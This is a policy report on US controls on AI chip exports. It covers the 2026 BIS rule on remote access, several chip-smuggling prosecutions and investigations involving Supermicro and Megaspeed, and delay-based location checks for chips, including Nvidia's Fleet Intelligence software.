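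Besides asking about headquarters, suppliers must find out whether the data center checks its customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. But the rule does not clearly state how much ownership makes a customer Chinese. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes Chinese-controlled companies among those that trigger the licence requirement, while most other summaries mention only where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A cautious supplier would have to investigate a company with a large Chinese shareholder even if its headquarters and parent were both in Singapore.

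BIS also said that a licence had been required since 2023 if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of its computing power. A rental can exceed this older limit but not the new one, or the reverse. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s, it exceeds 50% but uses only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit. If it rents 4,000 of 10,000, it is below 50% but uses more than five times the new limit.

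Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator that followed this instruction could meet the older limit and still break the new one.

### What suppliers have to find out

Chipmakers and server companies sell to data centers and have no direct contact with the people who rent the chips. Under the rule, BIS still expects them to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and have it ready for the agency. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. If the supplier ships without resolving the problem, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

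This gives data centers a strong reason to cooperate, because an operator that can't answer may be unable to buy more chips. An operator's ignorance of its customers, or a confidentiality agreement like those common in Malaysia, no longer protects its supplier. Katten recommends that operators' contracts ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits and suspension. These terms would help a careful operator find out who its customers are working for, but only if someone carries out the audits.

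The duties continue after delivery. If a data center later starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its approval. Whoever holds the chips must get that approval, even an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement (National Law Review, 2026).

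Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This mainly threatens their future supply of chips, so an operator that already has enough may be less worried, although its hardware will become outdated.

The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the customer, the computing power and the checks it made. The exemption applies only if the chips are used for nothing else, and it excludes any system that generates new text, images or software. An operator would therefore need to know what the chips compute, but it often doesn't. For example, a customer could run a recommender system during the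 day and train a language model on the same chips at night.

The exemption may not last, even for existing services. Katten noticed that the rule sets no time limit on the exemption for data centers that serve recommender systems, but BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that they need a licence after 90 days.

### Five countries and monthly reports

The second part of the rule covers where chips are sent, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to be higher. BIS will consider each application individually, taking into account how well the country controls exports and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Department can add other countries to the list.

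Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The 2023 rule already required licences for the country, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule as restoring earlier requirements for several groups of countries, so this requirement may not be entirely new.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter reports to BIS every month. Each report lists the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption does not cover the rule on renting, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without the licence but still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

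The reports will give BIS a partial register of chips in the region, similar to the international registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed in 2024. But each entry records a sale or transfer, so the register will not show whether the chips are still there six months later or who is using them.

### What BIS can check for itself

BIS can compare the monthly reports with its own license files and Nvidia's sales records, and it can send officials to a data center. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that BIS carried out an in-person check at Megaspeed and interviewed the company's then chief executive. Such a visit can show how many chips a building holds, but officials would need the operator's contracts, invoices and login records to learn who rents them.

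Most of the evidence about renters will therefore come from data centers. The data center's operator checks its customers, the supplier collects the results, and BIS can ask the supplier for them. Each company earns money from a sale or rental that an honest answer might prevent. The supplier at least risks penalties if it ignores a warning sign, but it has few ways to discover a customer the operator has left out.

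An omission is easier to hide at a large site. A data center with 10,000 H100s reaches the limit if Chinese companies use 7.6% of its chips, while one with 100,000 reaches it at less than 1%. Even if BIS knew exactly how many chips were in the building, it could miss a rental several times the limit, because the chips would be in the right place and working normally.

Outsiders can confirm even less, because the data centers' customer records go only to suppliers and BIS. A large customer that suddenly moved its work might leave traces in company accounts or news reports, as the rush to secure capacity before the rule did.

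### Doubts about BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS had long said its regulations did not cover it. The law firm WilmerHale sees the new rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and questions whether the law supports all of it. The firm also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That support suggests BIS doubted its authority but doesn't prove it, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

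BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Formally, it regulates the chips, not the rental service. When a company ships chips to a data center that will rent them to a Chinese customer, the shipment is plainly an export, and BIS has long set conditions on what buyers may do with exported goods. Its position is weaker when the chips are already abroad, because it has to argue that a data center "transfers" a chip by accepting a new customer, even though the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition existing data centers would violate by continuing without a licence after 90 days.

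BIS's most disputed claim is that the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and that the words "for an entity" also covered data centers that mainly served such companies. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable", and Katten recommends that companies consult a lawyer before reporting anything.

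The companies have a reasonable defence. BIS indicated in 2009 and 2014 that renting was not an export, and its May 2025 guidance treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign without mentioning a general 50% limit, at least in Mondaq's summary. But the word "for" is broad enough to include a data center built for one Chinese customer, and a company that bought thousands of chips only to rent them to that customer would find it harder to claim it had misunderstood.

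BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster expects the limit of 12 million TPP and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. As of early December, data centers still had time to apply for licences, end their Chinese contracts or reduce them to just below the limit.

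## Smuggled chips and the limits of sales records

The November rule makes suppliers responsible for finding out what happens to chips after a sale. A supplier's records usually cover only the first buyer, listing the name on the order, the price and the delivery address. A customer in China can have a company in another country place the order, and the records will look normal. Two very large cases from 2026 show how little sellers and officials knew about what happened after the first sale.

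### The Supermicro indictment

Super Micro Computer, known as Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* calls the case the biggest American chip smuggling prosecution since the export controls began in 2022.

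The prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. That figure covers everything Company-1 bought, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. The department gives a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China.

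Those weeks came just before the Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Southeast Asia. Business Standard quotes a message from January 2025 in which Liaw allegedly urged Company-1 to speed up its orders before May 13. At the time, exporters needed no licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so BIS had no application to examine. The first leg of the journey would have been lawful if Company-1 had really been the user.

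Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court documents, says they held shipments and began audits, but that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and undermine the audits. In August 2025 the company audited a warehouse where, prosecutors say, the defendants had placed non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Chang had allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that the compliance staff had apparently failed to detect the scheme. According to the indictment, however, someone was suspicious enough to stop shipments, although this did not prevent the servers from leaving.

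Within days, BIS ordered a freeze on shipments to Company-1, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department inspected the stored servers in December 2025 and allegedly found replicas too. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

The Justice Department has not said what first made officials suspicious. The freeze came before the inspection, so the suspicion probably came from another source, perhaps the company's audits or an informant. Company-1 had been buying servers since the year before the freeze. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023, almost two years before the freeze.

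In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has postponed his trial to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

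Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that any "current" member of senior management knew of the scheme, or that the company had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties. These findings are compatible with everything in the indictment, because Liaw was no longer a manager and a sale through Company-1 was not a direct sale to China. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone knew of diversion, though Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

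Journalists have named the companies that prosecutors left unnamed. Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Company-1 was a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. The Next Web (2026) identifies the Thai company as OBON and notes that prosecutors had charged neither OBON nor Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

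### A conviction in Texas and charges in Georgia

Prosecutors called a smaller case in Texas the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). They had bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Hao Global had almost no assets, and investigators traced more than $50 million of its money to China.

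Before the first shipment, Hsu's supplier could have asked where the money came from, the same question raised by the earlier example of a small software company with an $11.5 million cloud bill. The prosecutors' public account does not show whether the supplier, a bank or somebody else alerted the authorities. The authorities acted in time to seize millions of dollars' worth of chips and, according to prosecutors, stopped about $100 million more from leaving.

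Other cases took longer. In March 2026, prosecutors in Georgia charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips through Thailand in 2023. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that one of them had ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a California supplier, and that 600 contained a controlled chip. If the charges are true, the supplier's records would have shown a large sale to a Thai company for more than two years before the alleged smuggling became public.

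### Megaspeed and the boxes Nvidia did not see

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company where BIS carried out its in-person check, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the chips went to China, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No indictment sets out what investigators think happened, so the public evidence comes mainly from press reports and what Nvidia told Congress.

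Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed itself. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports his testimony that the computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

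Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates the listing to June 2025 and adds that Huang claimed he learned of it only later. Neither report dates the blocked inspections or gives the share of the boxes Nvidia saw.

Huang also testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. This is only weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because Nvidia could not look everywhere. Megaspeed's refusal doesn't prove smuggling either, since a cloud company may have ordinary reasons to keep a supplier out of its storerooms, such as confidentiality agreements with customers. But Nvidia considered it serious enough to give up a very large customer.

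In public, Huang had sounded much more certain. *Lawmakers Accuse Nvidia CEO Of Dodging Questions About AI Chip Smuggling* (Boudreaux) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he had said several times in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any chip diversion". Huang replied that his statements were truthful. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Warren also accused him of falsely claiming to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. She cited press reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai. If those reports are right, journalists found chips that Nvidia's inspections had missed.

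Nvidia also seems to have known little about the official investigations. In late summer 2025, Teter called the Commerce Department official in charge of chip controls to ask whether BIS had been involved when Singapore police questioned a Megaspeed executive. It had not. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance* attributes this account to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The account suggests that Nvidia, BIS and the Singapore police were each looking into Megaspeed without routinely sharing what they knew.

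### What Nvidia told Congress

Huang testified to the Senate at the end of three days of questioning. On December 1 he spoke to members of two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours. The lawmakers said he acknowledged that Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. Hindustan Times describes this as a reversal of years of denials.

Teter answered the same committees' questions for nine and a half hours the next day. The lawmakers came away unsure who at Nvidia was responsible for complying with export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter, but Teter said it wasn't him. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Teter could often describe Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government in detail. Daily Sabah reported both accounts, and no transcript is public. If Mast is right, Nvidia's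 legal department knew a good deal about the company's customers, but it may still not have known where their chips were.

In the public hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but it means little, because a seller that does not look beyond its first customer will seldom believe that a customer is diverting chips.

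Nvidia has since said it will require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, also told a Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, but a person familiar with the investigations told KIOS that officials do not see the company as a target.

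### Estimating the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discovered. CNAS produced the best-known estimate of the total, which is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so CNAS extrapolated from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. The report drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. The $1 billion may include some of the servers in the Supermicro case.

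To compare these figures, dollars have to be converted into chips. The 750 servers in the Georgia case cost about $227,000 each. If each held eight AI chips, the usual number, that is roughly $28,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server:

| Figure | Period | Value | Chips at $28,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's central estimate | 2024 | about $4 billion | 140,000 |
| Financial Times' minimum | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 36,000 |
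| All of Company-1's purchases | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 89,000 |
| Alleged diversion through Company-1 | Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 18,000 |

Servers with newer chips such as the B200 cost more, so the true numbers for 2025 could be half as high. The estimates are still reasonably consistent. The Financial Times' rate would amount to $4 billion over a year, the same as CNAS's central estimate for the year before. If the prosecutors are right, the low end of CNAS's range looks doubtful, because even if each chip cost twice as much, one intermediary would have handled about 9,000 chips in a few weeks of 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 9,000 chips could complete a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

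Sales totals and satellite images together are far too imprecise to reveal chip smuggling on the estimated scale. Epoch AI's count for March 2026 left about 15 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for after subtracting the chips in known data centers from those sold. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be less than 1% of that remainder, and even 500,000 would be only about 3%.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

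When a Chinese developer releases a strong model, outsiders can try to infer what hardware it used. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek put the training at 2.79 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. It said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of the whole project.

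The Commission's second method of counting offers a way to test the claim. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

To do this in 2.79 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, or a sixth of its peak 8-bit speed. That is quite achievable, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. But the figures all come from DeepSeek, and they cover only one run, not every chip the company had.

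In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, relying on a count by outside analysts, alleged that DeepSeek had used tens of thousands of chips that were restricted from export to China. That description also covered chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally before they were restricted. The United States restricted the H800 only in October 2023, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, only in April 2025. Even a correct total would therefore not show how many chips, if any, were smuggled.

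In material accompanying a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s, the generation before the H100. Chinese companies could buy these lawfully until the first controls in 2022. DeepSeek has thus confirmed having both H800s and A100s, neither of which would have required smuggling. Only analysts' estimates and officials' allegations support the claim that it also had H100s, which Nvidia could never lawfully sell to China without a licence. If DeepSeek did have them, American export records would show at most a sale to someone else.

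### Paying informants

Brokers, warehouse workers and shipping agents can know where smuggled chips are going long before officials do. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed without objection on May 20, 2026, would pay them to report it. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports, keep informants' identities confidential and open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The bill would also bar employers from punishing workers for reporting, according to NTD. When the Senate voted, a companion bill had cleared a House committee but not the full House.

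A fine of $50 million would earn an informant a reward of $5 million to $15 million, probably more than a warehouse worker could earn in a lifetime. But BIS must first collect the fine, and a shell company like Hao Global may have no money to pay it. Informants would be most likely to be paid when the offender is an established manufacturer or cloud company. The ban on retaliation would also be hard to enforce for a worker in Bangkok or Singapore whose employer has no business in the United States.

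Even so, a tip can identify the real customer when sales records don't. In 2024, Supermicro's records listed a buyer in Southeast Asia, and its directors' review of export transactions found nothing wrong. If the allegations are true, several people at Company-1 already knew that the servers were for customers in China. A report from any of them would have given BIS a reason to inspect a year earlier.

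## Checking where a chip is by signal delay

Sales records show a chip's intended destination, and an informant may know where it went. A chip that is running and online can also provide evidence of its location, because the time it takes to answer a message limits how far it can be from the sender. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification.

### From a delay to a distance

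The check uses a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and confirms that the signature came from that chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

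The owner can't prepare a reply in advance, because the number is different every time. A computer nearer the landmark can't reply in the chip's place either, because it doesn't have the key.

The signal travels out and back, so the formula is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a correct reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

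A fast reply can clear a chip, because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than the connection allows. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km. It might be in Shenzhen, or in the building next door with a congested connection, so a slow reply only gives officials a reason to look further.

Fibre speed is not the absolute limit. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner who used one could make a chip seem nearer than it is. Officials can guard against this by putting the higher speed into the formula, but they then need faster replies to rule a place out:

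| Round trip to Kuala Lumpur | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an IEEE Spectrum article about location checks, compares the idea to Apple's Find My service. The purpose is similar, but Find My shows a phone as a point on a map, while a single delay measurement only places a chip somewhere inside a circle around a server, often thousands of kilometres wide. Measurements from several servers narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

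### A design for export controls

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne worked out how to apply the method to AI chips. They rejected two better-known ways of locating a device, GPS and internet addresses. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centers, and one research team faked them for about $200. Internet addresses are easy to disguise by routing traffic through a computer in another country.

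Brass and Aarne doubted that any delay method could reliably pinpoint a chip whose owner was determined to mislead. But export officials often need to know only that the chip isn't in a restricted country, and one fast reply to a landmark in a permitted country can establish that.

The paper illustrates this with measurements between ordinary data centers. A signal took 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between Tokyo and Osaka, so the Tokyo data center could be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. Between Shanghai and Osaka it took 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km and rules out neither Japan nor China. Part of North Korea is also within 933 km of Osaka, but Brass and Aarne thought it very unlikely that a chip in such a poorly connected country could reply so quickly.

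The distance limit calculated from a delay is often far larger than the true distance, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the chip could be anywhere. Such delays also make it hard to use the stricter test, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne tried that test on real measurements and thought it might fail to clear a legitimate chip more than half the time.

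Landmarks therefore need good connections to the data centers they check, and there must be more of them near restricted countries. Brass and Aarne estimated that a few dozen landmarks at most would cover the world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly reached China within a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

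Much of the necessary hardware already exists. AI chips lacked secure enclaves in 2020, but Nvidia has since added them, starting with the H100. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain a suitable key.

### Tests so far

Few people have published tests on real AI chips. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, but gives no accuracy figure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls an H100 prototype "rudimentary".

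Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from studies of ordinary computers. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. An implementation plan that builds on their work and has the same title cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. An error of 100 km would not matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but it could make a chip in Gdansk, Poland, appear to be in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

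Owners can also reduce accuracy by deliberately delaying signals. In a 2010 study that Brass and Aarne cite, such delays moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Delays can mislead a system that estimates a position from several measurements, but they are less useful against a check that relies only on the chip's maximum possible distance. Adding delay increases that distance, which makes it harder to confirm that the chip is in a permitted location.

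To handle ordinary network noise, the implementation plan has each landmark send about 20 challenges and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. The landmarks also measure delays to one another. The distances between landmarks are known, so these delays show how far a signal usually travels in a given time on local networks, which is less than the speed of light in fibre would suggest. Using this shorter distance gives a smaller circle, but physics no longer guarantees that the chip is inside it. The plan sets the limit so that about 95% of the measured distances fall within it.

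Most AI chips also can't communicate with a landmark directly, so the server's general-purpose processor has to pass on the challenge and return the signed reply. The processor must not have access to the AI chip's key, or an owner could move the chip elsewhere and leave the processor behind to sign replies in its place.

Researchers at CSET compared delay checks with alternatives including video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in for examination. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling conditions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar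 than delay checks. The result is strong within the model, but there is little practical experience with delay checks to show whether the model's assumptions are right.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks continuously and following up suspicious results with a video call or a visit. BIS has too few staff to inspect every data center, so the main benefit of the delay checks would be a shorter list of places to visit. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the 2024 study of cloud providers, made the same point in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He said that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would at least show which ones had very likely not been smuggled.

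### What Nvidia built

Nvidia had working location software by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported on December 9 that the company had demonstrated it privately in the preceding months. It would be an optional update for customers. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include older ones.

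The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a product Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. Its main commercial purpose is to help data center operators look after their equipment. The operator installs a small program, or agent, on its servers. Nvidia says the agent continuously sends measurements from the chips to a cloud service, which raises an alert when something seems wrong.

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, in which a remote Nvidia service compares each chip's signed statement with a list of approved values. This can show that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but locating the chip requires a delay measurement or some other evidence.

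TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service works with three generations of chips but offers attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200, the chips in the Texas smuggling case. For these, the service apparently has to rely on reports from the operator's software that the chip hasn't signed. The H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware could support signed replies and that the gap is in the product.

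At first, any operator could decline to install the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that the software was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia began to add pressure in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

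Representative Bill Foster said that month that Nvidia had privately told him it could locate its AI chips, according to *NVIDIA*, an article by Βλαχάκης (2026) for the Greek site Techblog.

On November 30, the day before Jensen Huang's closed-door interview in the House, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not announced when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

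Nvidia could enforce the requirement by refusing to sell more chips to a neocloud that doesn't comply. That would be a serious threat to a company that wants to grow, but much less of one to a buyer that needs only one large delivery. Many smugglers would not be neoclouds. According to Tom's Hardware, the research group C4ADS traced chips to China through research projects and shell companies, which the announced requirement would not cover unless they also ran a cloud business.

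### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says the service currently covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that the company did not give the total number of chips that the requirement should cover, so outsiders cannot calculate what share is covered so far.

Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s through 2025. The 100,000 enrolled chips would make up about 0.5% of that total if they were all H100s, or about 1.7% if they were all B300s, which each count for about 3.4 H100s under the export rules' measure of performance. The share is probably lower now, because Nvidia has sold many more chips in 2026.

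Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. The two groups probably overlap very little, because until November most operators that installed the software did so by choice, and smugglers had good reason not to.

The requirement could raise coverage quickly if Nvidia applies it to large neoclouds, since one company can own tens of thousands of chips. Officials would learn most from a list of chips that should be enrolled but aren't. Nvidia could compile part of that list from its sales records, although these often identify only the first buyer.

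### Who sees the results

The operator's agent sends its data to a cloud platform run by Nvidia, where the operator can view the data on a dashboard. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in a region where they are not allowed. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Both could be true if customers can choose what to share, but neither article explains how sharing works. This matters for enforcement because an operator that controls the location data could withhold records that would incriminate it.

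BIS will apparently see results only when it audits an operator. The news agency IANS describes the requirement as a tool for those audits, and Nvidia has not announced a continuous feed to the government. The public will see only the totals that Nvidia chooses to announce.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so a customer or a security researcher can check what it collects. They can't tell from the code how often the service would report the wrong country, because that depends on Nvidia's servers and on the networks between them and the chips. Independent researchers could find out by enrolling chips in known places and comparing the results, but there is no such test in the reports about the service. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits, so the audits may rely on something weaker than the signed and timed replies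 that Brass and Aarne proposed.

Outsiders sometimes find chips on their own. In October 2026, the security company Lava discovered 32 of Nvidia's B300s at internet addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Their operators had left a monitoring tool publicly accessible, and it showed each chip's model and identification number. Lava warned that the finding was "not definitive", because an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. A delay check, which would have required the operators' agreement, could have settled the matter if the chips had sent fast, signed replies to a landmark in another country.

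### What the check can miss

A chip doesn't respond to a delay check while it is switched off, in a warehouse or in a shipping container. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a major limitation, because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. A delay check could not have distinguished the computers that Megaspeed left in their boxes from any that had already gone to China.

The replica servers in the Supermicro case show how much the timing of a check matters. A replica with the right label can fool an inspector, but it has no key and can't sign a challenge. The replicas would have failed if the auditors had asked the warehouse to connect a random sample of servers and run the check. With automatic checks alone, their failure to respond would have looked normal for equipment in storage.

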